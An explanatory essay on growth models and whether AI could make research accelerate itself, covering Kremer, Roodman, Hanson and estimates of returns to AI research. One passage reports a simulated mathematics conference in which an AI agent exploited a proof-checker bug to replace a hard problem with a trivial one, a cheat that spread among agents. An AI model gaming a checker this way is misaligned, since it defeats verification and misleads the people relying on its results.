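Someone still has to evaluate all those recipes. Jones replies that people can dismiss chicken ice cream at a glance, much as chess grandmasters find good moves without examining most of the alternatives. AI may be able to do this where people can't. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) gives the example of Atomwise, a company that uses AI to predict which of an enormous number of molecules might make safe and effective drugs.

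In their model, a researcher can reach only part of the world's knowledge, and that part becomes a smaller share of the total as knowledge grows. AI can help by finding relevant papers, which widens the researcher's reach, or by predicting which combinations will work. The second ability depends on a search parameter, θ. A researcher who can reach n ideas has Z = 2^n combinations to choose from, and makes discoveries in proportion to (Z^θ − 1)/θ. As θ falls to zero, this expression becomes log Z, the same logarithm as in Jones's model. A small positive θ makes little difference at first:

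| Ideas within reach | Discoveries if θ = 0 | Discoveries if θ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 28 | 32 |
| 400 | 277 | 1,500 |
| 4,000 | 2,773 | about 110 trillion |

If θ stays above zero, however slightly, the growth rate eventually rises without limit. Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ falls back to zero in the end, because they expect the search to become too complex for any technology. Under that assumption, a better prediction tool speeds up growth for a while before growth returns to its old rate. Wider access to knowledge raises the long-run rate permanently, but growth remains exponential.

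This assumption decides the outcome, but they don't measure θ. They make the assumption partly because unbounded growth would break any reasonable growth model. But a constant θ can't be right for long either, since nobody could make 110 trillion discoveries, let alone use them. The model is most useful between these two cases. If better AI keeps raising θ while complexity lowers it, growth could accelerate for years and still settle into an exponential.

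The combinations that AI finds might also differ from those that people find. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models ideas as points in a network. In this model, AI makes every kind of combination easier, but it has the largest proportional effect on combinations of ideas that are far apart. That would help where specialists know too little of one another's fields to see a connection. But the Yale economist Songyuan Teng asks whether recombination crowds out fundamentally new ideas. If it does, AI would make it easier to find useful combinations while leaving fewer new ideas to combine.

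### Cultural accumulation as a model

Agrawal and colleagues find that when θ is above zero, merging two research teams more than doubles their discoveries, because the members pool what they know. Some anthropologists think population size has had a similar effect on whole societies. In a 2004 model by Joseph Henrich, people copy the most skilled person they can find. Most copies are worse than the original, but occasionally someone does better. The best of many imitators tends to beat the best of a few, by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the population, as in Jones's best of K draws. So a large enough group keeps improving its skills, while a small one slowly loses them.

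Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago, and where people later stopped making bone tools. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing and other marine foraging tools in ten Pacific island societies. They counted 13 types on Malekula, which had about 1,100 people, and 71 in Hawaii, which had about 275,000. Islands in closer contact with others tended to have more tools than expected from their population alone.

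Both cases are disputed. Tasmanians may have given up bone tools because they no longer needed them, and ten islands are a small sample. Mark Collard and colleagues found that the toolkits of hunter-gatherers depended on how risky their environment was, with no clear effect of population size. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that population size does not explain the changes in prehistoric culture that others had attributed to it. More minds in contact can plausibly accumulate more skills, but the record does not show how large the effect is, and even in Henrich's model it grows only with the logarithm of population size.

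Unlike Henrich's learners, AI systems can copy a skill without loss, so even a small population of them need not lose skills over time. But a million copies of one model may all produce the same ideas, which would make them a poor substitute for a million independent learners.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might pass from human-level to superhuman ability, use human evolution as a map of machine self-improvement. They distinguish three mechanisms:

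- Genetic improvement changes the code, the design of the model or the hardware, which correspond to human genes.
- Memetic, or cultural, improvement adds proofs, tools, notes and other data that save effort later. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman chess this way, by training on the results of its own searches while its design stayed fixed.
- Cooperative improvement comes from division of labour. Specialists use fewer resources for the same work, and the savings pay for a larger group with more specialists. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity while also having to grow food.

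Recent growth in human capabilities has come mostly from culture and cooperation, because genes change slowly. AI developers can change a system's design quickly, so design changes could matter much more for machines than genetic changes have for us. Gains from cooperation are less certain, because specialists in today's AI teams are often the same general model with different instructions. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question whether such uniform groups can become much more capable than their members.

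They also describe an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that systems trained on human concepts can recombine those concepts but cannot form new ones. They write that a model trained only on science from before Newton seems unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without calculus or a concept of universal gravitation. The barrier may be real, but AI has evidently produced important new results by recombining existing concepts. The same report lists a proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts produced in a single batch.

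### Combinations that are hard to test

*The Post Science Paradigm of Scientific Discovery* (2025) proposes that AI could cause a double-exponential expansion in science's "possibility frontier". This might well be true, since the number of subsets of ideas grows double-exponentially whenever the number of ideas grows exponentially. But Jones's calculation shows how double-exponential growth in possibilities can produce output that grows only exponentially, or even more slowly. Turning possibilities into output requires rejecting the bad combinations, and the effort this takes varies enormously from field to field.

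A computer can check a formal proof or run a piece of code almost at once. In AI research, small experiments can quickly test many changes, but others can only be judged in a full-sized model. Even an automatic test can go wrong. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which one AI agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. This way of cheating spread rapidly through the group by cultural transmission, although some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers.

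New products have to succeed in the market, which is a slower test. In *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) treat the aeroplane as a glider combined with an internal combustion engine. They argue that people had always made new goods by combining existing ones, and that the Industrial Revolution was when this process finally exploded. They count only goods that add value, because people have little reason to keep making something worth less than what it replaces.

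That reasoning is much weaker for laws. A bad law can last because it suits the people in power, and it can also suppress good combinations elsewhere. Koppl and colleagues retell a Roman story about a craftsman who showed the emperor a cup of unbreakable glass. The emperor had him killed, fearing the invention would make gold worthless.

Laws also take a long time to test. A machine could draft all 780 pairs of 40 policies in an afternoon. If each pair needed four years to show its effects, one country testing them one at a time would take 3,120 years, and fifty countries working in parallel would take more than 60. Simulations could rule out some pairs, but only if they correctly predicted how people would respond. Voters might still disagree about which results were good.

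There may be no agreed test for customs, or for culture more broadly. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how AI now affects the creation, transmission and selection of culture, with recommender systems helping to determine which ideas catch on. This can make selection very fast, but a recommender that favours whatever holds people's attention won't necessarily give the next round better ideas to combine.

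## Has human growth ever sped itself up?

World population took about 1,850 years to double in the millennia after people began farming, and only 37 years in the late twentieth century. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, compiled estimates going back a million years. The more recent ones imply these average growth rates:

| Period | Population | Growth per year | Doubling time |
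|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 4 million to 170 million | 0.04% | 1,850 years |
| 1 to 1500 | 170 million to 425 million | 0.06% | 1,130 years |
| 1500 to 1800 | 425 million to 900 million | 0.25% | 280 years |
| 1800 to 1900 | 900 million to 1.6 billion | 0.6% | 120 years |
| 1900 to 1960 | 1.6 billion to 3.0 billion | 1.0% | 67 years |
| 1960 to 1990 | 3.0 billion to 5.3 billion | 1.9% | 37 years |

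The rise was uneven. Population did not grow between the years 200 and 400, and it fell in the fourteenth century, when the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people. World output grew and shrank much as population did until about 1800, because most people lived barely above subsistence and extra output mainly went to supporting a larger population. Since then, income per person has risen as well.

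### More people, more ideas, more food

Kremer explains the acceleration by a loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. An idea takes the same effort to invent however many people use it. So if everyone has the same chance of inventing something, a larger population improves technology faster for all its members.

Let N now stand for the number of people and A for the level of technology. Land is fixed, so twice as many farmers grow less than twice as much food. With land's share of output at about a third, output is proportional to AN^(2/3), and output per person to A/N^(1/3). Kremer then makes two assumptions:

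1. Population always grows until output per person is back at subsistence. N^(1/3) therefore rises in proportion to A, which makes the growth rate of N three times that of A.
2. The growth rate of A is gN, where g is the research productivity of one person.

Together these make the growth rate of population 3gN, so that

dN/dt = 3gN²

This is the standard growth equation with an exponent of 2. Dividing by N² shows that 1/N falls at a constant speed:

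1/N = 1/N₀ − 3gt

The right-hand side reaches zero at t = 1/(3gN₀), when N becomes infinite. The curve is a hyperbola, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

Kremer compared population with its subsequent growth rate over 37 periods. Each extra billion people was associated with annual growth about half a percentage point higher, and population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Leaving out everything before 200 BCE barely changes the result. If population had continued to follow this rule from its 1960 level of 3 billion, it would have become infinite around 2023.

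This correlation can't show that more people cause more ideas, since anything else that sped up over the same period could also explain it. Kremer therefore looked for societies that could not borrow technology from one another. Around the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and nearby Flinders Island off from each other. If all five began with similar technology and the same number of people per square kilometre, the larger regions had more inventors, and their technology should have advanced faster.

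| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Density in Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched by design) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | – |

By 1500, technology in the five regions ranked in the same order as their land area. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, but they had boomerangs and spear-throwers, which Tasmanians lacked. The last people on Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If land area made no difference, the chance of the five regions falling into this order would be 1 in 120.

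The sizes of the gaps fit less well. The model predicts about a sixth of the real density for the Americas, and to match the Old World it needs feedback about six times as strong as the estimate from world population figures. The regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate, and five cases are too few to separate the effects of those differences from the effect of population. The test is decent evidence that larger connected populations invent faster, but weak evidence of how much faster.

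### Doomsday on Friday the 13th

More than thirty years before Kremer, three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois had fitted almost the same curve. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, reasoned that most animals compete harder as their numbers rise, whereas people can communicate and so act together, like a single player in a game against nature. They fitted this formula to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ:

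N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

Here τ is the number of years left until population becomes infinite. The best fit put that date at 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026, give or take 5.5 years. The fit's typical error was about 7%. They calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

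They were partly joking. The University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula tongue-in-cheek and notes that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. But the formula did well for another three decades. Population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

After that, the formula failed badly. It gives about 27 billion people for the start of 2020 and 179 billion for November 2025. In November 2025 the world had about 8.3 billion people, and the population was growing by a little under 1% a year. Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that the growth rate had peaked at 2.1% in 1968.

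Population growth slowed because fertility fell as people got richer, not because of hunger or crowding. Demographers call this the demographic transition. In Kremer's fuller model, it happens because population can grow only so fast, since people take time to have and raise children. As technological progress accelerates, output eventually outgrows population and income per person rises. Parents then give up more wages for the time they spend on children, so they have fewer and invest more in each child's education. More food no longer leads to more people, and the loop breaks because of the income growth it produced. The 1960 formula left out income.

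### One curve or a few jumps?

Output can keep driving growth after population stops responding to it, because a richer world can spend more on research and equipment. Roodman, who did this work for the funder Open Philanthropy, gives a simple example in which an economy starts with one unit of technology and one of all other inputs, and produces one unit of output. If both inputs double, output quadruples, because the economy has twice the resources and uses each twice as well. Reinvesting those four units in each input takes both from 2 to 6 and output to 36, so output grows fourfold in one generation and ninefold in the next.

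Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model of this kind to world output since 10,000 BCE. The model includes random shocks, such as plagues and wars, whose effects carry over into later growth. In the preferred version, the growth rate rises with output to the power 0.55, which corresponds to a growth exponent of 1.55. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. That range accounts for imprecision in the fit, but not for the possibility that the equation has the wrong form.

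Roodman does not expect infinite output, because new technology takes time to spread and the economy needs energy and natural resources. When he added resources that growth uses up to the model, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. Roodman concludes that the human economy is less stable than its recent record suggests and could move sharply in either direction.

When the model is fitted only to data from before 1820, 1870 or 1913, it gives less than a 10% chance of output as high as it actually was in that year. Since 1990, output has been lower than the model predicts. A sudden jump followed by steadier growth would produce this pattern.

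Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, reads all of history this way. In Hanson's preferred model, growth within each era is exponential:

| Era | Doubling time of output | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 (estimated) |

The sum of a few exponentials can look like smoothly accelerating growth. Suppose 99% of an economy grows by 0.1% a year while a new sector, 1% of the total, grows by 5%. The whole economy then grows by about 0.15% a year. After about 95 years the new sector makes up half of the economy, and overall growth has reached about 2.6%. It eventually levels off at 5%, more than thirty times the initial rate, although neither sector's own growth rate has changed.

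Hanson's model misses the historical figures by 1.7% on average, against 10% for the best hyperbola. This comparison makes the model look better than it is, because it has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three. The model has also matched growth since 2000 poorly. The doubling time should have been falling from about 15 years towards 6.3, but by Roodman's figures output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

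The two readings differ most about what comes next. On Roodman's curve, growth should already be speeding up. On Hanson's, growth can stay steady for a long time and then jump. Hanson calculated that if the next jump resembled earlier ones, output would double every one to two weeks, and a later version of the paper gives a doubling time of days. This forecast rests on only three transitions, two economic and an earlier one from the evolution of animal brains, so it shows that a large jump would have precedents but can hardly predict its size.

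### How reliable are the ancient figures?

For most of this history nobody counted the population. The historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled many of Kremer's and Roodman's figures, wrote that they had not pulled their numbers out of the sky, or at least "not often." *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The output figures add little independent evidence. For example, Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people multiplied by an assumed subsistence income of $400 per person.

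Kremer argued that random errors in the population estimates would tend to hide the pattern he found, in which larger populations grew faster. If historians underestimate the population in one century, growth into the next looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly. But a single error at the right date can make growth appear to accelerate when it didn't. If the population in year 1 was 255 million instead of 170 million, growth would have averaged 0.042% a year before that date and 0.034% from then until 1500, so the acceleration between the two periods disappears. An error of that size is well within the 75% margin that Roodman quotes for that year.

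Roodman also tried raising or lowering the whole series, by a factor of 2.7 for the oldest figures and by much less for recent ones. The projected date moved only to 2043 or 2050. This tests the effect of a bias in one direction, but it leaves the curve's smooth shape intact. Garfinkel disputes that shape and thinks a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbola.

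Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a reply below Garfinkel's essay that the period from 1 to 1500 may provide almost no information. He still preferred continuous acceleration, because it needs fewer adjustable numbers and because growth kept speeding up after 1500, when the figures become more reliable. This is a reasonable argument for acceleration over the past five centuries, but it doesn't show that one law has governed growth since the invention of farming.

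Another objection is that growth has shown no sustained acceleration in the United States, long one of the richest and most technically advanced countries. Income per person there has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, the period with the best data. Some of the growth in world output since then has come from poorer countries catching up, which cannot continue indefinitely. Roodman replies that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. Standard economic models produce steady growth only because economists assume that technology and population grow at fixed rates. The steady period could therefore be a pause, but after two centuries it could equally be normal for a rich economy.

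### Could machines restart the loop?

If the loop broke because richer people stopped having more children, AI might restore it. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) suggests that AI could turn money directly into researchers. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, from the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if machines can replace workers well enough. Output would pay for more machines, some of which would do research, and their ideas would raise output again.

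Falling fertility cannot be the only reason acceleration stopped. World population more than tripled during the twentieth century, so in Kremer's simple model the growth rate of technology should have tripled too, but it did not. Kremer also considered a version in which technology gets harder to improve as it advances. If each inventor adds a fixed amount to technology, A, instead of a fixed percentage, the growth exponent for population falls from 2 to about 1.67, so population growth in the ancient past is still hyperbolic. But once population stops responding to output, the growth rate of technology slows. Machine researchers would let higher output increase the number of researchers again, but they would not make ideas easier to find.

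Kremer's rough estimates can be used to test whether the restored loop would be strong enough. They put λ, the elasticity of research output with respect to the number of researchers, at 1.2 and φ, the effect of existing technology on further discoveries, at 0.4. In the recipe model with machine researchers, growth accelerates if λ + φ is above 1, and here the sum is 1.6. This favours acceleration, but less than it seems to, because a λ of 1.2 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their results, which is optimistic if they often duplicate each other's work. The calculation also relies on the disputed ancient figures. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that forecasts of explosive growth in general depend on which side of such a threshold the returns fall.

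History is an even weaker guide to how fast a machine loop would run. The human loop could run only as fast as children grew up and ideas spread with migrants and traders. Copying an AI researcher avoids these delays, although the copies may think too much alike to have the same effect as additional people.

The AI feedback loop would also depend on the owners of AI systems choosing to spend their returns on more research. They could spend them on something else, just as parents with higher incomes chose to have fewer children. Roodman's projection does not account for this kind of response because it assumes that people keep reinvesting output in the same way however rich they become.

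## How strong must the feedback be, and how fast do ideas get harder to find?

Most attempts to work out whether AI research could accelerate by itself use an equation that Jones published in 1995, long before the recipe model. Jones wanted to explain why the number of researchers in the United States had risen steeply for decades while economic growth stayed roughly steady:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

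This is the recipe model's equation for new ideas in different letters, with 1 − β in place of φ. A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ sets the overall pace. The exponents describe two things that hold research back:

- λ measures duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 41% faster.
- β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The growth rate is δL^λA^(−β), so if β is 0.4, the same researchers achieve a growth rate 24% lower once A has doubled.

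With a fixed number of researchers and any β above zero, technology's growth rate keeps falling. If the number of researchers grows exponentially, technology eventually grows exponentially too, at λ/β times the growth rate of the research staff. At this rate, the extra researchers exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is 0.5 and the research staff grows by 4% a year, technology improves by about 2% a year.

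### When AI does the research

Now let A be algorithmic efficiency, and suppose that AI systems do all the research. The size of the research workforce is then the available compute, C, times the efficiency with which AI uses it, so L = CA. Ord notes that Solomonoff and Moravec had used the same step in their models of faster chips. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, this is the standard growth equation with a growth exponent, p, of 1 + λ − β. So p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, and growth speeds up if the extra workers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find.

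Two cases show how close together acceleration and slowdown can be. Both have a λ of 0.5 and a first doubling that takes six months:

| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Growth exponent, p | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | about 7% shorter | about 7% longer |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 3.7 years | 7 years |
| Time until A is infinite | about 7.5 years | never |

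The percentages come from the ratio between successive doubling times, which is 2^(β − λ). In the accelerating case, the doublings take 6 months, 5.6, 5.2 and so on, for a total of 6/(1 − 0.933), or about 90 months. In the slowing case, the eleventh doubling takes a full year.

The ratio r determines whether growth accelerates, but not how quickly. For example, r is 1.25 both when λ is 1 and β is 0.8 and when λ is 0.25 and β is 0.2, but A becomes infinite after 3.9 years in the first case and 14.7 years in the second. Predicting the pace therefore requires separate values for λ and β, which are much harder to measure than their ratio.

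The substitution L = CA also assumes that halving the compute needed to train an AI system halves the compute needed to run it. Most of the data are about training, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how much compute each system needs to run.

### Adding up several loops

People still do much of AI research, and one gain in efficiency can lead to the next through more than one feedback loop. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give a rule for such cases based on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input. The rule is to multiply the elasticities along each loop, then add the products. If the total is above 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining.

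The accelerating case above has two feedback loops. In the first, existing technology directly affects further progress, with an elasticity of 1 − β, or 0.6. In the second, 1% more efficiency means 1% more AI workers, who make progress 0.5% faster, an elasticity of 0.5. The two elasticities add up to 1.1, which equals p.

Suppose instead that AI does only part of the research, so that 1% more AI labour adds only 0.6% to total research effort. The second loop is then 1 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, and the total falls to 0.9. Growth slows even though r is still 1.25. An r above 1 is therefore enough only if AI can do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues apply a version of this test to measured productivity gains and judge that the loop is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be strengthening.

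The elasticities can also change as AI improves. Suppose training a model has two necessary steps, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only the second. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total compute to 55% of what it was. Making it infinitely efficient cuts the total to 50%, so overall efficiency can at most double until someone improves the first step. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt" and think AI progress will very likely have them, because AI helps with some parts of model training much more than others.

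### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how strongly a gain in AI capability would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and makes it into the next system, and σ is how fast further progress gets harder. A small gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if R is above 1, and its effects fade if R is below 1.

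R is closely related to r. In the Jones model with AI researchers, a is λ and σ is β, so R equals r if every gain gets through. But χ can make a large difference. If r is 1.25 and a quarter of the potential benefit is lost on the way to the next system, R falls to 0.94.

In Burtsev's basic model, more staff or compute would speed up progress without changing R, because they scale up the feedback and the growing difficulty equally. So fast progress is not evidence that R is above 1. It is also possible to miss that R has just passed 1, because the loop amplifies gains so slowly at first that it looks like ordinary progress.

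Burtsev also includes the delay before a gain produces a better research system. However much research goes on in the meantime, a small lead can grow at most R-fold per cycle. If R is 1.25 and a cycle takes six months, the lead can grow by at most 25% every six months.

Amplification can end without anyone interfering. In one of Burtsev's examples, x measures progress from 0 today to 1 at the limit of the current approach, and σ is 2/(1 − x). If χa stays at 3, R starts at 1.5 and falls to 1 when x reaches 1/3 and to 0.75 when x reaches 1/2. A new approach could move the limit and start the process again.

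Several companies together can also sustain acceleration that none could sustain alone. Suppose that at each of two labs, a 1% gain leads to a further 0.8% gain at the same lab and, because staff move and ideas leak, a 0.3% gain at the other. Each lab alone has an R of 0.8, but 1% gains at both labs lead to further gains of 1.1% at both, so the pair has an R of 1.1. Someone monitoring a single company could therefore find that its own figures look safe while the industry as a whole is accelerating.

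All of this is theory so far. Burtsev describes the scenarios as demonstrations rather than forecasts. Nobody has yet measured how much an improvement in AI research ability raises the productivity of later AI development.

### What the estimates of r say

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two other economists. They found that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors took ever more research. For the US economy as a whole, they estimated a β of about 3.1, assuming that λ is 1. That makes r about 0.32, so doubling research input would eventually raise productivity by only 25%.

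Between 1948 and 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a rough estimate of 0.27. This is close to the figure of about 0.25 that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) got in *Estimating Idea Production* by fitting a statistical model to the same data.

These figures do not directly measure the strength of an AI loop, because doubling the productivity of farms or factories does not double the number of researchers the way doubling AI efficiency does in the model above. They do show that r can be far below 1 over a long period, and that growth can stay steady while ideas get harder to find.

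Software is a closer comparison. Erdil and colleagues had the most detailed data for Stockfish, a free chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They counted a gain of about 100 Elo points in playing strength as a doubling of efficiency, and used the number of test runs per day as the research input. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. With the fitted values of λ (0.39) and β (0.48), each doubling would take about 6% longer than the last if AI took over the work and compute stayed fixed.

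For four other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of improvement, and they counted the authors publishing in each field as the research input:

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic puzzle solvers (SAT) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
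| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but three of the ranges extend below it. The exception, SAT solving, shows how thin the data are. Its two-year doubling time comes from the traditional doubling time for hardware and a finding that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from evidence of this kind that the software loop could overcome diminishing returns. After accounting for the compute that experiments need, they thought r could reasonably be anywhere from 0.5 to 2 today. Forethought's research note puts the chance that the software loop would accelerate by itself at about 50%, without accounting for deliberate restraint such as regulation.

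The same note gives higher values for the hardware loops. For chip technology, it starts with an r of about 5, counting all research inputs, and reduces this to 3 because people's thinking makes up perhaps 60% of those inputs. It then doubles the figure to 6 because better chips allow more capable models as well as more copies. It cuts the result by about a third because ideas will get harder to find, and lowers it further because chips are nearing physical limits. For chip production, doubling the number of robots could double the number of new robots they build, so r is about 1 before counting any improvements to the robots. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at roughly 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

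When the loops run together, their r values add, so a software loop of 0.7 and a chip loop of 0.5 would combine to produce accelerating progress. Forethought raises its estimate to about 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three. These percentages are judgements, and the step that doubles r from 3 to 6 matters more than any single measurement. The estimates also share some uncertainties. If greater intelligence turns out to help little with research, every loop is weaker.

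### Why the estimates are fragile

It is hard to know what to count as research. Counting people who write papers is easy, but it doesn't measure the effort spent on making software more efficient. Even Bloom and colleagues dropped many cases because they could not match an improvement with the research behind it. The fall in the price of light, for example, came partly from generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

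The US data have a more basic weakness. Research input and productivity both rose so smoothly that 66 years of observations contain about as much information for telling λ and β apart as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues could not statistically rule out that λ was zero, which would mean that adding researchers made no difference. That is hard to believe, but the reasons for rejecting it have to come from outside these data.

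Dividing one growth rate by another, as in the rough US calculation, can also give a very inaccurate estimate of r, because the ratio equals r only when growth has been steady for a long time. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, which gives a ratio of 2.4. That is almost three times the fitted value, which is below 1.

The compute used for AI experiments has grown alongside the number of researchers. If compute accounts for half of past progress, and both grew equally fast, then an r of 1.4 for the two together becomes 0.7 for researchers alone. Because that is below 1, progress would slow down if an AI workforce had a fixed number of chips. Eth and Davidson argue that there are ways around this limit.

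Another adjustment goes in the other direction, because estimates based on efficiency count only doing the same things with less compute, not doing new things. Davidson and Houlden think counting new abilities raises r significantly, and after adjusting both ways they settle on 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

The speed of algorithmic progress is itself uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues take a 2024 estimate that efficiency in pretraining, the large training run, triples every year. They assume that research input also triples, which gives an r of exactly 1. But they list other estimates of progress as well, and the choice matters a great deal:

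| Measure of efficiency | Gain per year | r if research input triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small training runs | 1.35× | 0.27 |
| Pretraining at the scale of notable models | 2.1× | 0.68 |
| Pretraining, the 2024 estimate | 3× | 1 |
| All stages of training, lower estimate | 3.5× | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, higher estimate | 10× | 2.1 |

The estimate of research input could also be far off. Staff numbers at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and if total input only doubled each year rather than tripled, an r of 1 would become 1.6. Input could also have grown much faster than threefold recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had risen a hundredfold in six months.

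### Does progress come from ideas or from scale?

The two lowest figures in that table come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier study had found that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy.

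Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models), made the small model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap. Adding estimates for improvements that could not be tested, such as better data, still left the total below a hundredfold.

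They then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extending the trend to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, they estimated these gains:

- The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of about 352.
- A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training data accounts for 3.7.
- Everything else they included accounts for 2.6.

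These gains multiply to about 3,360. The first two depend on scale. Measured logarithmically, so that each doubling counts the same, they account for 88% of the total gain.

The case for a software explosion on fixed compute is weaker if most past efficiency gains appeared because companies kept training larger models. Researchers, human or artificial, may then be unable to repeat those gains once compute stops growing. Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured rate of progress can depend entirely on which older model is used for comparison. A series of ever larger models of one recent design appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM. But the same series is twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at every size, so its growth rate by that comparison is zero.

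The largest models in the experiments, though, had fewer than 30 million weights, so a small error in the trend makes a large difference when it is extrapolated to the scale of 2023. Even the total of 3,360 differs from the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out the reinforcement learning that has driven much of the progress since.

The past pattern also might not continue if compute stopped growing. Companies may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to use them there. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers with fixed compute would have a reason to look for other methods, as university laboratories already do to some extent. They also report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 700-fold by 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year at a fixed level of ability,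 much faster than Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale figure. This makes a software explosion on fixed compute look more plausible than the experiments alone suggest, but matching GPT-2 is a single target that many people have worked on.

### How large could a software explosion be?

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated how much progress would follow from better software alone if AI took over all of AI research. They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%. A year of progress here means the combined gains from better software and more compute in a year at recent rates, so software alone would have to match the gains from both.

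Their simulation draws three uncertain quantities at random, over and over:

1. How much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over the research.
2. The value of r, which decides whether progress then speeds up or slows down.
3. How far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Returns get worse as it approaches them, so every explosion in the model comes to an end.

The range given above for r is 0.4 to 3.6. If the logarithm of r is uniformly distributed over that range, there is about a 58% chance that r is above 1.

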